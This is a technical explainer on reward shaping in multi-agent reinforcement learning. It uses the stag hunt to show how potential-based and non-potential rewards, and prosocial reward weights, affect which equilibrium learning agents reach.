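# Non-potential reward shaping in multi-agent games: moving learning agents to cooperation in the stag hunt

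## The stag hunt and why learning agents settle for the safe outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, the designer adds a reward to the one the task already gives, usually to speed up learning or guide it in a better direction. When several agents learn in the same environment, the added reward can also change what each agent gains by responding to the others, and therefore the behavior the group settles into.

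Many games have several stable outcomes, and agents that learn side by side often settle into a poor one even when a better one is available to all of them. A designer can add a reward u to the original game's reward r, so that the agents learn from r + u instead of r (notation from *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma et al., 2024). The rules of the game and r don't change, so the designer can still judge the result by r. One family of additions, potential-based shaping, leaves the game's stable outcomes unchanged. Non-potential rewards don't guarantee this and can change the agents' incentives, which is sometimes what the designer wants.

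The usual test case is the stag hunt. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces it to an example Rousseau published in 1755 when discussing the origins of the social contract. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, but each can leave to hunt something smaller.

### The game and its two equilibria

In the two-player version, both players choose simultaneously between Hunt and Forage. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs, with the numbers from the running example in brackets.

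| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h (2) | g (−6) |
| **Forage** | c (1) | m (1) |

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, count any game with h > c ≥ m > g as a generalized stag hunt. The payoffs used here come from the "medium risk" setting of Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. In this setting, foraging yields 1 whatever the partner does, so c = m. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, also allows c > m, where foraging yields slightly more if the other player hunts because there is less competition for the hares.

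A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The running example has two in which nobody randomises. In the cooperative equilibrium, both players hunt and each gets 2, but would get 1 by switching alone. In the safe equilibrium, both forage and each gets 1, but would get −6 by switching alone. The cooperative equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it pays both players more than the safe one. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player hunts with probability 7/8, but learners that drift even slightly from it in either direction move further away.

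Which action is better depends on how likely the partner is to hunt. Call that probability p. Hunting is at least as good as foraging when

p·h + (1 − p)·g ≥ p·c + (1 − p)·m.

Collecting terms gives p·(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)·(m − g). The left side is what an agent gains by hunting with a partner who hunts, and the right side is what it loses by hunting alone, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the hunting threshold:

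p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c).

In the running example this is (1 + 6)/(2 + 1 + 6 − 1) = 7/8. Compared with the safe choice, an agent gains 1 by hunting with its partner and loses 7 by hunting alone, so hunting is worthwhile only if the odds that the partner also hunts are better than seven to one.

When p* is above one half, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant, meaning that a player who considers the other's two actions equally likely does better to forage. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced this criterion in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. Wang and colleagues use an equivalent test, which multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the cooperative equilibrium and 7 × 7 = 49 for the safe one.

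### How doubt feeds on itself

The agents in most of this literature are independent learners. Each improves its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if such agents settle on fixed actions, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but this does not determine which one.

The paper uses a very simple learner to show how the choice comes about. The learner holds a belief p about how likely its partner is to hunt and plays the best response to that belief. It then raises p if the partner plays Hunt and lowers p if the partner plays Forage. In one example, two fairly optimistic agents start with beliefs of 0.90 and 0.80, and each moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen.

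1. The first agent expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 from hunting, which beats 1, so it hunts. The second expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so it forages.
2. The first agent receives −6 and its belief drops to 0.81. The second has seen its partner hunt, so its belief rises to 0.82. Both are now below 0.875.
3. In the next round both forage. Each takes the other's foraging as evidence, and the beliefs fall to about 0.73 and 0.74, then to about 0.66.

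Nothing in the model pushes them back up. Both agents initially assigned a probability of at least 80% to the other hunting, but they end up foraging permanently, for half the payoff they could have had. Each agent chose correctly at every step, given its beliefs.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. In this model, two agents that both start with beliefs above p* keep hunting because each sees the other hunt, while two that both start below p* keep foraging. If the starting beliefs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then in the running example, where p* = 7/8, both agents start above p* in (1/8)² of cases, about 1.6%, and both start below it in (7/8)², about 77%.

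In the remaining 22%, one agent hunts and the other forages, and the outcome depends on the learning rule, which determines whose belief crosses the threshold first. If both agents use the rule above with small, equal steps, the hunter nearly always switches first, since its belief has at most an eighth to fall while the forager's usually has much further to climb. The mixed starting points where the forager switches first add only about 0.2 percentage points to the cooperative basin, for a total of 1/56, or 1.8%. If instead one agent hardly updates and the other learns fast, the slow agent's starting belief determines the outcome, and both end up hunting from one in eight of all starting points. A slow-learning hunter can therefore lead the pair to cooperate, though it may receive −6 quite a few times before its partner switches.

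### A payoff that neither equilibrium pays

Once learning has finished, nobody hunts alone, so the payoff g appears in neither equilibrium. The two stable outcomes pay 2 and 1 whatever the value of g. But p* depends on g, so changing g moves the boundary between the basins. The agents encounter g during learning, while they are still unsure of each other.

Wang and colleagues ran the game at three values of g with deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate how much each action is worth. They trained pairs from 1,024 random initialisations in each setting. The last column shows how often ordinary independent learners reached the cooperative equilibrium; the other columns follow from the formula, assuming uniform beliefs.

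| g | p* | Both start above p* | Both start below p* | Runs ending with both hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/4 | 6.3% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| −6 | 7/8 | 1.6% | 76.6% | 8.6% |
| −10 | 11/12 | 0.7% | 84.0% | 0.0% |

The results match the threshold's predictions only in their ordering. There is no reason to expect the percentages to agree, because a freshly initialised network does not hold a uniformly distributed belief. The change from one run in four to none came from altering a payoff that no trained pair receives.

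The same threshold applies to learners that hold no explicit beliefs. In the running example, if the partner hunts with probability p, the expected reward for hunting exceeds that for foraging by 8p − 7. A policy-gradient learner shifts probability towards whichever action has been yielding the higher reward, so it moves towards Hunt only while its partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time. If two such agents begin by choosing at random, the expected reward for hunting is 3 lower than for foraging, and both immediately start moving towards Forage.

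Exploration makes this worse. Reinforcement learners take some random actions to learn their rewards, and Wang and colleagues had their agents do so 30% of the time at first, decaying to 1% over 20,000 steps. If a random action is equally likely to be hunting or foraging, a partner that has already learned to hunt does so with probability 0.85 at the start, just short of the 0.875 needed to make hunting the better reply. So for roughly the first thousand steps, hunting is the wrong reply even to a partner that has learned to hunt. At g = −10 that period lasts about 3,500 steps, while at g = −2 it never occurs. This effect is consistent with the last column of the table, but probably doesn't fully explain it.

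Games with more than one move add a further difficulty, because agents have to discover a whole sequence of actions to hunt. In a Markov game, agents act over many steps, and their joint actions change a shared state, which affects what they can earn next. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a Markov stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Walking over a plant earns 1 point, stepping on the stag together earns each agent 5, and stepping on it alone brings a penalty. In the main version, the stag moves towards the nearest agent. In a variant where it ran away, hunting together was still an equilibrium, but agents facing fairly large penalties never learned to do it because they so rarely stepped on the stag at the same moment while exploring.

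### What game theorists and experimenters had already found

Harsanyi and Selten's theory, as Crawford describes it, gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. It would select the joint hunt in the running example, because rational players can see which equilibrium is better for everyone and can expect each other to see it. Harsanyi later moved away from that ranking. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) proposes a theory that starts from the strength of each player's incentive to use a given strategy and selects the equilibrium with the highest theoretical probability of emerging.

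*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread and members occasionally switch at random. It proves that in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, a large population ends up, in the long run, at the risk-dominant one. To see why, suppose 100 agents play the running example against one another. If all of them forage, roughly 88 have to switch to Hunt by chance before hunting becomes the better reply. If all of them hunt, about 13 chance switches to Forage are enough to make foraging the better reply. When chance switches are rare, 13 at once is far more likely than 88 at once, so the population spends nearly all its time foraging.

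Over the length of an actual training run, the starting point and the basins predict what learning agents will do better than this argument does. Thirteen simultaneous accidents are still very unlikely, so a population that begins by hunting could go on hunting for much longer than any training run lasts. The argument also assumes that accidents are about equally common in both states. If agents experimented much more when they were doing badly, the prediction could reverse.

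People run into the same trouble, at least in groups. The best-known evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Crawford describes its design and results in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1, but a person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

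All seven effort levels are equilibria when everyone picks the same one, and all players agree on which is best. Choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly, with 72% of subjects reaching the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing 7, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% had done so by the fifth round. After the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds, even though the group had just coordinated almost perfectly on 7.

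Pairs behaved quite differently. With the same payoffs and a fixed partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Group size explains part of the difference. Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. That is a modest requirement with one partner, but fifteen others choosing independently would each have to be about 95% likely to choose 7. Even at the 96% seen while effort was free, the chance that all fifteen would do so is only about 54%. Group size can't explain the whole difference, though, because when the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, efforts drifted with no clear trend. Crawford suggests that subjects in fixed pairs were also trying to influence what their partner would do next, which makes little sense when partners change every round.

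### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt differs by one inequality from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Hunt as cooperation and Forage as defection, c is greater than h in the prisoner's dilemma, so a player gets the highest payoff by defecting on a cooperating partner. Defection is a best response to any move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, so no belief about the partner makes cooperation worthwhile, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. Repeated play can support it if players can punish past defections. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is already an equilibrium of the single round, and the problem is reaching it. An added reward must stay in place to sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in the two-player stag hunt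 it can in principle be temporary, because once both agents expect the other to hunt with probability above 7/8, the game's own payoffs give each of them a reason to keep hunting.

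## Deciding whether potential-based shaping is enough

Hunting together is already an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so the designer only needs to lead the agents to it. Potential-based shaping preserves every equilibrium, but in a stag hunt played once it doesn't change anything else either, so it can't help. In a longer game it can change the behavior the agents learn, though not always in the way the designer intended.

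### A reward that the agent later pays back

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a reinforcement learner to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this failure as the motivation for a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999.

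Their solution was to make the agent give back what it earned whenever it lost ground. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward that comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in the next step is worth 9 now.

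To see what F does to the agent's return (its total discounted reward), add up the extra payments along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so the added reward shifts every strategy's return by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking. A cyclist may still receive some added reward on one side of the circle, but riding in circles gives it no overall gain.

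Ng, Harada and Russell proved that for a single agent, an added reward of this form never changes which strategies are optimal. The added terms cancel only if Φ is a function of the state and γ in the formula is the agent's own discount factor. If play goes on forever, γ must also be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero. If play ends, the final state's potential must be zero, or at least not depend on what the agent did.

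### From one agent to several

With several agents there is usually no single optimal strategy to preserve, because the best strategy for one depends on what the others do. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) therefore hold the other agents' strategies fixed, which leaves the remaining agent with a single-agent problem. The added reward shifts every return in that problem by −Φ(s₀), so the agent's best responses stay the same. The Nash equilibria also stay the same, because they consist of mutual best responses. The argument applies to each agent separately, so the designer can give each one a different potential or shape only some of them.

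Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the same result another way and also prove the converse, that the potential form is necessary. Suppose an added reward depends only on the states before and after a move and does not have the potential form. Then, for some pair of states, the total added reward on the direct route differs from the total on a route through a third state. Suppose the detour brings Δ more. Lu and colleagues construct a game in which one player chooses between these routes, and the original reward is Δ/2 for going direct and zero for the detour, so the player should go direct. The added reward makes the detour better by Δ/2, which changes the equilibrium.

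The construction uses a game chosen so that the added reward changes its equilibria. If going direct had originally been worth 2Δ, the same added reward would have changed nothing. The necessity half therefore guarantees only that each non-potential reward, meaning an added reward that no choice of Φ can put into the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), changes the equilibria in some game. It may not change them in the game the designer cares about. Non-potential rewards come without a general guarantee, so the designer has to work out their effect game by game.

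### In a one-shot stag hunt, nothing moves

A stag hunt played once starts in a single state s₀ and ends after one round. If the potential is zero at the end, the added reward is γ·0 − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀), whether the agent hunts or forages. Setting Φ(s₀) = −5, for example, changes the payoffs of the running example from h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −6 to h = 7, c = m = 6 and g = −1. The hunting threshold p* is still 7/8 because it depends only on differences between payoffs, so an agent that was too doubtful to hunt before the reward was added still will not hunt.

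A designer could try to get around this by giving each outcome its own final state with a different potential. Suppose γ = 1 and the state "hunted alone" has a potential of 8. Hunting alone now yields −6 + 8 = 2, which beats the 1 from foraging, so hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does and the safe equilibrium is gone. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the guarantee fails here because, when play stops after finitely many steps, the potential of the last state remains in the sum of rewards, and the agent's actions can determine which state that is. Devlin's remedy is to set all final potentials to zero, most simply by adding a last step in which the agent loses the 8. This restores the guarantee, but hunting alone then yields −6 again and the safe equilibrium returns.

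Only some rewards that depend on the players' actions change the stag hunt's equilibria. If the designer gives an agent a bonus of 3 whenever it hunts, p* falls from 7/8 to 1/2. If the agent instead gets the bonus whenever its partner hunts, h and c both rise by 3 and p* stays at 7/8, because the agent's own choice doesn't affect the bonus. Neither bonus is potential-based, but the second leaves every equilibrium of the game unchanged.

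*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) applies the same best-response test to the equilibrium guarantee. It fixes the partners' policies and checks whether an agent's set of best responses survives the change of reward. The method replaces the original reward with a learned one that should rank whole courses of play in the same order. The supporting theorem assumes a deterministic environment, which matters in the stag hunt because agents are unsure what their partners will do. For example, p* is 3/4 when g = −2 and 7/8 when g = −6, although both payoffs put the four outcomes in the same order. A reward that preserves this order therefore keeps the two pure-strategy equilibria but can move the boundary between their basins. A potential-based term also preserves the differences between returns, so it can't move that boundary in the one-shot game.

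### In a repeated stag hunt, the bonus is a loan

If the same two agents play round after round, the state can record what both did in the previous round. The designer can now attach a potential to having hunted. Let Φ be 5 in every state where the agent hunted last round and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The agent then receives these amounts on top of its payoff from the game:

| | It hunted last round | It foraged last round |
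|---|---|---|
| **It hunts now** | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | 4.5 |
| **It forages now** | −5 | 0 |

In either column, hunting now brings 4.5 more than foraging now. One round later, the agent loses 5 for having hunted, whatever it does then. Discounted by one round, that loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which exactly cancels the gain, so an agent that looks ahead correctly has no extra reason to hunt.

A short-sighted learner that counts only the current round's reward includes the shaping term's 4.5 bonus for hunting but ignores the 5 that will be deducted next round. Any deduction for having hunted last round is the same whichever action it takes now, so that doesn't affect its choice either. Without the shaping term, hunting beats foraging by 8p − 7, where p is the probability that the partner hunts. With it, the margin is 8p − 2.5, so the threshold for hunting falls from p = 0.875 to about 0.31. Two such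 learners that begin by choosing at random would now both move towards Hunt. Raising the potential from 5 to 8 would increase the bonus to 7.2, enough to make even hunting alone look better than foraging.

The theorem still holds, but it applies only when the formula uses the learner's own discount factor. If the learner discounts by δ and the designer uses γ, each act of hunting after the start earns a net bonus of (γ − δ) times the potential. The bonus is zero when the two match, 2 in this example when δ = 0.5, and 4.5 when δ = 0. The term is therefore a non-potential reward for the short-sighted learner. To keep the guarantee for that learner, the designer has to set γ = 0, which leaves −Φ(s), a penalty that is the same for both actions.

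A patient learner can also overvalue hunting for a while. Suppose it uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. When it first hunts, it receives the 4.5 straight away. Its estimate for hunting accounts for the repayment only after it has visited the states that follow and lowered its estimates for them. Until then it hunts more often, and its partner learns from what it does. By the time the estimate is correct, the partner may have started hunting as well.

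### The same equilibria, a different outcome

This early distortion is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learner receiving the potential-based term behaves exactly like one that receives no added reward but starts with its estimates for each state raised by Φ(s). After the same experiences, the two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates makes the same choices for both. Devlin and Kudenko show that the proof extends to several agents learning at once. The equivalence holds for learners that store their estimates in a table, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks. He cites a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to the potential can noticeably change how well shaping works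 in deep learning, although in theory it makes no difference.

For a single agent with enough experience, the starting estimates affect only how long learning takes. In a game with several equilibria, they can also affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a coordination game similar to a stag hunt. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which yields 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't, so the risk is worthwhile only if they match at least 95% of the time. Devlin and Kudenko ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

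| Added reward | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Coordinating on the risky branch in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Coordinating in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | On the safe branch, with coordination falling to 0% |
| Non-potential reward for mismatching | Mismatching |

The two potentials moved the agents in opposite directions, but always to an equilibrium of the original game. The non-potential reward gave the agents 30 for entering the mismatch state, which more than offset the loss of 10, and they settled on an outcome that is not an equilibrium of that game. After 2,000 episodes, agents receiving the potential that favoured matching were already more likely to coordinate than agents without shaping ever became.

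Devlin's thesis reports a case that reverses these results, with the potential that favoured mismatching producing more coordination than the one designed to encourage it. Devlin repeated the experiment with the same potential values, but with runs of 500 episodes and a safe reward of 5 instead of 9, which lowers the required chance of matching to 75%. Although this made the risk more attractive, agents without shaping coordinated less than 10% of the time. Devlin attributes the reversal to the potential drawing agents onto the risky branch, where they discovered for themselves that matching gives a higher reward. Since the payoffs and the length of the runs both changed between the two studies, it is unclear which change reversed the effect. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged, but a designer has to find out by experiment which one it will favour under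 a particular training setup.

Devlin also proved that the guarantee holds when the potentials change during learning, provided that the agent uses each state's potential from the time it visited that state. In one test, the potentials were random numbers that never converged, and the agents still never learned to mismatch. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for dividing credit among cooperating agents, relies on this result. It turns each agent's estimated contribution into a potential, updates the estimates during training, and sets the potential of final states to zero. Bahrpeyma points out that if a program training on stored experience recomputes the potential of the state the agent arrived in but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the proof doesn't apply.

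### Social reward shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The earliest of these multi-agent experiments, *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008), deliberately used potentials to choose among equilibria. Pairs of agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields 3 each, mutual defection yields 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. The state was the previous joint action, as in the repeated stag hunt above. The researchers checked all sixteen deterministic strategies with a one-round memory and found three that are best responses to themselves from every state. The most profitable of the three was Pavlov, which cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects otherwise.

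They used the long-run value of each state under Pavlov as its potential. With their discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring random exploration, two Pavlov players who have just chosen the same action earn 3 per round from then on, for a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If they have just chosen different actions, they both defect once and then cooperate, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Defecting once from mutual cooperation is worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, less than 30, so Pavlov is an equilibrium. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, defecting would be worth 30.2 and Pavlov would no longer be an equilibrium. The researchers note that this version needs a two-round memory.

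The shaped agent was a Q-learner that started from these values instead of zero. Wiewiora showed that this is equivalent to receiving the potential-based term. Babes and colleagues paired the shaped agent with an ordinary Q-learner for 40,000 rounds, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds. The table compares the shaped agent's payoffs with those of an ordinary Q-learner in the same position.

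| Learner paired with an ordinary Q-learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Shaping made the bad runs much better but barely changed the typical run. The shaped learner still defected against a partner that always cooperated, and earned about 3.97 per round, just like the ordinary learner. The theorem predicts this, because shaping doesn't change the agent's best response to a fixed partner.

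The experiment does not show how much the shape of the potential mattered. The shaped learner's estimates started near 30 everywhere, while the ordinary learner's started at zero, and high starting estimates encourage an agent to try all its options before settling on one. A third learner that started at 30 in every state would have separated that effect from the effect of the two-point penalty for disagreement, but Babes and colleagues did not include one. They report that the method is sensitive to learning rates. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to the partner before the partner can adapt to it, and the benefit disappears.

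### Why the partner's reward is not a potential

Another natural way to encourage cooperation is to add some of the partner's reward to the agent's own. Suppose the partner hunts in the running example. The partner then gets 2 if the agent hunts too and −6 if the agent forages, so adding the partner's full reward to the agent's raises the payoff of hunting relative to foraging by 8. This term isn't potential-based, because in a one-shot game a potential-based term is the same for both actions. It isn't potential-based in the repeated game either, because what a potential-based term adds in one round it must subtract in the next, whereas the partner's reward is added every round and never subtracted.

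Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to make the same distinction. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be good engineering, but argues that the designer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. This rule also makes sense for the stag hunt, even though the designer's target equilibrium already exists there. A non-potential reward can create or remove other equilibria, and results for the altered game don't automatically carry over to the original.

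### Potential games are something else

Game theorists use the word "potential" for a different idea, and Garrido-Merchán warns that people regularly confuse the two. In potential-based shaping, the potential is a number the designer assigns to each state. In an exact potential game, it is a property of the game itself, which assigns a number P to each combination of actions. When one player switches actions and the others don't, that player's payoff must change by the same amount as P. Any switch that raises a player's own payoff therefore also raises P, which is shared by all the players even if their payoffs differ.

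Every symmetric two-player game with two actions is a potential game, including the stag hunt. One potential for the stag hunt, P, is h − c when both agents hunt, m − g when both forage, and 0 when only one hunts. An agent that switches from foraging to hunting gains h − c if its partner hunts and loses m − g if its partner forages, and P changes by the same amount in each case. In the running example, P is 1 at the cooperative equilibrium and 7 at the safe one.

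This structure guarantees that players who take turns improving their own payoffs will eventually stop, because P can't rise forever. They stop at one of the two equilibria, depending on where they start. P is highest at the safe equilibrium, which is also where players are most likely to be in the long run if they make occasional random mistakes. So learning in a potential game may converge and still end with everyone foraging.

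A designer can also change a game's payoffs to turn it into a potential game, as *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) proposes. Despite the similar name, this change is a non-potential reward in the terms used here, not potential-based shaping. The procedure preserves equilibria at which every player would lose by switching alone, but it can also create equilibria that the original game didn't have.

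## Making agents value each other's rewards and choosing the weight

In the running example, foraging reduces a hunting partner's reward by 8, which a selfish agent ignores. If the designer adds part of the partner's reward to the agent's own, the agent becomes willing to hunt at lower odds that its partner will hunt too. The designer must choose the weight on the partner's reward, but in this game no weight short of complete selflessness rules out foraging.

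### How the weight moves the threshold

Peysakhovich and Lerer give an agent i with partner j the objective

U_i = (1 − α)·R_i + α·R_j,

where R_i and R_j are the two agents' rewards from the game and α is the prosocial weight. A selfish agent has α = 0, an agent with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and an agent with α = 1 ignores its own reward.

The weight has no effect when both agents choose the same action, because they then receive the same reward. It matters only when one hunts and the other forages. With α = 0.5, the payoffs in the running example become:

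| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2 | −2.5 |
| **Forage** | −2.5 | 1 |

In general, a lone hunter now values its outcome at (1 − α)g + αc instead of g, and an agent that forages while its partner hunts gets (1 − α)c + αg instead of c. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is at least as good as foraging when

p·h + (1 − p)·[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p·[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)·m.

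Collecting terms gives

p·[h − c + α(c − g)] ≥ (1 − p)·[m − g − α(c − g)].

The weight adds α(c − g) to what the agent gains by joining a hunting partner, and takes the same amount off what it loses by hunting alone. These two changes cancel in the sum of the brackets, so the denominator of the threshold stays the same:

p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

In the running example, the threshold is 7(1 − α)/8. It falls from 0.875 at α = 0 to 0.4375 at α = 0.5, and reaches 0 only at α = 1. It drops below one half when α exceeds 3/7, so hunting becomes the risk-dominant choice if both agents have a weight above about 0.43.

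Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any generalized stag hunt, the basin of the cooperative equilibrium grows with either agent's weight. They also prove that there is a weight ᾱ, above 0 and at most 1, such that both agents learn to hunt if either agent's weight is at least ᾱ.

The proof begins by checking that the weight creates no new equilibrium in which the agents could get stuck. Hunting together pays both agents h, the highest payoff in the game, so it remains an equilibrium at every weight. An outcome where only one agent hunts is never an equilibrium, because the forager would do better to join in. Only the two original equilibria are left, and p* marks the boundary between them. Since c − g is positive in every generalized stag hunt, raising α lowers p*. Setting p* to zero gives

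ᾱ = (m − g) / (c − g),

which is at most 1 because c is at least m. An agent with this weight is willing to hunt however unlikely its partner is to join it. A partner that learns from what it observes will eventually start hunting too.

### Why foraging survives at ordinary weights

When c = m, as in the running example, ᾱ equals 1. A partner that forages then gets 1 whatever the agent does, so caring about that partner gives the agent no reason to hunt. The weight only shrinks the agent's own loss from hunting alone, from 7 to 7(1 − α), which reaches zero only at α = 1. At that weight the agent is completely selfless, and it is indifferent between hunting and foraging if it is certain that its partner will forage. Both foraging is therefore still technically an equilibrium, although any chance that the partner hunts makes the selfless agent hunt.

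By the theorem, any weight below 1 enlarges the cooperative basin in this game but does not guarantee cooperation. This is true even when both agents have α = 0.5, which is equivalent to a team reward because each agent learns from the average of the two rewards. Although the agents then have identical interests, neither benefits from being the only one to leave the safe equilibrium, because that would lower their combined reward from 2 to −5.

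A smaller weight is enough if a lone hunter helps its partner. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a stag hunt in which hunting together gives each agent a reward of 4, foraging beside a hunter gives 3, foraging together gives 1 and hunting alone gives 0. An agent that hunts beside a forager, instead of foraging too, loses 1 but raises its partner's reward by 2, so ᾱ is 1/3. More generally, ᾱ is below one half exactly when c + g is greater than 2m, that is, when hunting beside a forager raises the pair's total reward. This is impossible when c = m.

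Raising the weight above one half can also make an agent give up more reward than its partner gains. Suppose α = 0.9 and the partner hunts a tenth of the time. The agent hunts, because this frequency is above its threshold of 0.0875. Compared with foraging, hunting lowers the agent's own reward by an average of 6.2 per round and raises its partner's by only 0.8. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider weights up to 0.5 for this reason. At those weights, an agent sacrifices its own reward only if doing so increases the total.

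The same limit applies to the paper's corollary, which extends the theorem to symmetric games with more than two strategies. The corollary requires that any two strategies, taken on their own, form a generalized stag hunt, and that players are in equilibrium only when they choose the same strategy. Under these conditions, learning should lead to the best equilibrium if either player's weight is high enough.

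The proof ranks the strategies by what two players earn when both choose the same one. As α approaches 1, the prosocial agent's payoffs approach its partner's, and the partner never does worse when the agent moves from the partner's strategy to a higher-ranked one. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that the top strategy becomes dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the partner does. They compare strategies only two at a time, which doesn't quite establish dominance. It does show that an agent that puts enough weight on its partner's reward responds to any strategy below the top one with a higher-ranked one. The partner's best response is to match it, so the pair can reach the top strategy in steps.

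The proof also includes the claim that some weight below 1 is always enough, which is false when c = m for some pair of strategies. This equality holds in the two-player version of the effort game that van Huyck and colleagues ran with students. A player who chooses effort 1 earns $0.70 whether the partner chooses 1 or 7, and any player with the lower effort earns the same as if the partner had matched it. A prosocial weight of 0.5 would lower the chance of the partner choosing 7 rather than 1 that makes 7 the better choice, from one half to one quarter, but everyone choosing 1 would still be an equilibrium.

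### One prosocial agent or two

A designer may control only one of the agents. The belief model from the first section gives an idea of how much this matters. The table shows how often a pair in the running example ends up hunting, again with uniform starting beliefs and small, equal learning steps.

| Prosocial weight | p* of a prosocial agent | One prosocial, one selfish | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
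| 0 | 0.875 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.656 | 5.7% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 12% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 0.219 | 28% | 94% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a weight of 0.5, making the second agent prosocial matters more than making the first one prosocial. Suppose both agents start with a belief of 0.5 and move it a tenth of the way towards what they see each round. If both are prosocial, they hunt from the first round. If only one is, it hunts twice, while its belief falls to 0.45 and then to about 0.41, and gives up. By then its selfish partner's belief has risen only to about 0.60, well below the 0.875 it needs to hunt.

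The comparison changes if the agents learn at different speeds. If the prosocial agent hardly updates its belief while the selfish one learns quickly, the pair ends up hunting whenever the prosocial agent's initial belief is above 0.4375, which happens 56% of the time. Making the quick learner prosocial too would not raise this percentage, because it follows the slow learner either way.

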